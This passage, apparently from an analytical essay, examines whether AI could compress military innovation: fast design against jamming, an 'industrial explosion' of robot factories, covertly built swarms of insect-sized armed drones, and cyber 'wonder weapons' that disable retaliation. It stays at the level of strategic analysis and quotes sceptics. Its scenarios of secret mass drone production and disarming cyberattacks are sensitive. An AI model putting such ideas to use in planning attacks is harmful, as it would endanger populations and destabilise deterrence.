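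Faster thinking helps more when the enemy also adapts quickly. If the jamming changed every five days, new parts would always arrive too late, however quickly the workshop designed them. With a software fix, instant thinking would raise the drones' working time from one day in five to four days in five. Militaries that can make changes in software therefore have the most to gain from fast minds.

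A fast mind could prepare for many kinds of jamming, but it could not test its countermeasure to a device that the enemy had not yet built. Many units trying different versions at the front would learn more than a single mind thinking longer about one version.

### A century of military technology in ten years

*Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* argues that AI will probably compress a century of technological progress, including new weapons, into less than a decade. It estimates that fitting a century of progress into ten years would require total research effort to grow about 600-fold. It rounds this up to 1,000 and multiplies by ten to allow for slow experiments and scarce equipment, which gives 10,000. In its cautious scenario, AI research effort grows fivefold a year once it matches that of human researchers, or about ten-million-fold in a decade. (Elsewhere the paper gives ten-billion-fold,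 which does not match that rate.) Both figures are far above 10,000.

The weak point is the multiplier of ten, which is a guess and rests on the assumption that extra thinking can substitute for experiments and equipment. Slow experiments might hold research back, but the paper argues that overall progress depends on the average field, not the slowest. Researchers could also design much better experiments, reuse old data and run more simulations.

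The point about averages does not help someone who wants a particular weapon, because a bomb is useless until its slowest part is ready. The point is much more convincing for a country that wants any military advantage it can get. Such a country could concentrate on weapons for which waiting is a small share of development time, such as cyber weapons or better software for drones it already owns.

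To show how such a decade might feel, the paper describes the last hundred years as if they had happened ten times faster. The bombing of Hiroshima then comes three months after the Manhattan Project begins. On that schedule, the builders at Hanford would have had to finish their first reactor in five to seven weeks. Faster thinking alone could not have achieved this, so the argument also depends on faster building.

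The paper's answer is an "industrial explosion". If AI could direct robots as skilled as human workers, the robots could build factories that made more robots, and a shortage of labour would no longer limit production. Such robots would have removed Hanford's problem with staff turnover. Popp and colleagues report that so many workers left that the contractor, DuPont, hired over 94,000 people to keep an average of 22,500 at work. The paper uses the speed at which present factories produce goods to suggest that output could double every few years or even every few months. It also mentions doubling times of days or weeks, since some living things reproduce that fast. That pace would be closer to Yudkowsky's rapid infrastructure.

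The time needed to build a very large number of drones depends heavily on how quickly production doubles. The paper points out that one insect-sized armed drone for every person on Earth would fit inside a large aircraft hangar, and suggests that someone might build them quickly and in secret. Ukraine made about two million drones of all kinds in 2024. At that rate, building eight billion would take 4,000 years. If production doubled every year, it would take 12 years, and if it doubled every month, 16 months.

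Nobody has built an industry that reproduces itself without human workers. The paper compares the dexterity of today's general-purpose robots to an extremely drunk person's, and says people would have to help build the first good ones, so growth would start slowly. Better AI could speed up the design and control of robots, but building the first factories would still take roughly as long as construction does now. After that, the main wait would be the time the industry takes to double in size.

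### Sudden decisive weapons

If a single breakthrough could decide a war, the weapon would not need a century of progress behind it. Mitre's testimony lists the sudden appearance of such a "wonder weapon" first among five problems that advanced AI poses for national security. His example is a cyberattack that disables an enemy's ability to retaliate with cyberattacks of its own. Because this weapon is software, developing it would avoid most of the waiting that slowed the Manhattan Project. To illustrate what AI might make possible, he asks what the government would do if a company could produce the equivalent of a million top programmers on demand. That scenario involves more and better programmers, but does not require any of them to think faster than a person.

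Mitre presents the wonder weapon as a possibility, not a forecast. He also says that, in the history of military innovation, adopting a new technology has mattered more than making the breakthrough first. Adoption involves training people and reorganising armies, so waiting may take up a larger share of it than of the invention itself.

The political scientist James Fearon doubts that AI could make a disarming attack on a nuclear power reliable (in Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security*, RAND and the University of Pennsylvania, 2025). He argues that the attack would be extremely complex, that nobody could rehearse it against the real target, and that the defender could use decoys or keep vital systems off any network. If an attacker had to disable 100 weapons and had an independent 99% chance with each, it would have only a 37%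 chance of disabling them all. A fast mind could plan for many subjective centuries and still not know whether its 99% estimate was right.

An attack that would probably fail could still cause a war if leaders believed it would work. In the same collection, the security analyst Karl Mueller argues that stability depends on what decision-makers expect of AI, regardless of what it can do. A government that feared a rival was about to gain a decisive weapon might attack first, and rapid development would leave it less time to find out whether the fear was justified. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* calculates that the Cuban missile crisis would have lasted 31 hours at ten times the historical pace. Robert Kennedy, who took part in the negotiations, later wrote that he and his colleagues would probably have chosen a much riskier course if they had had to decide within a day.
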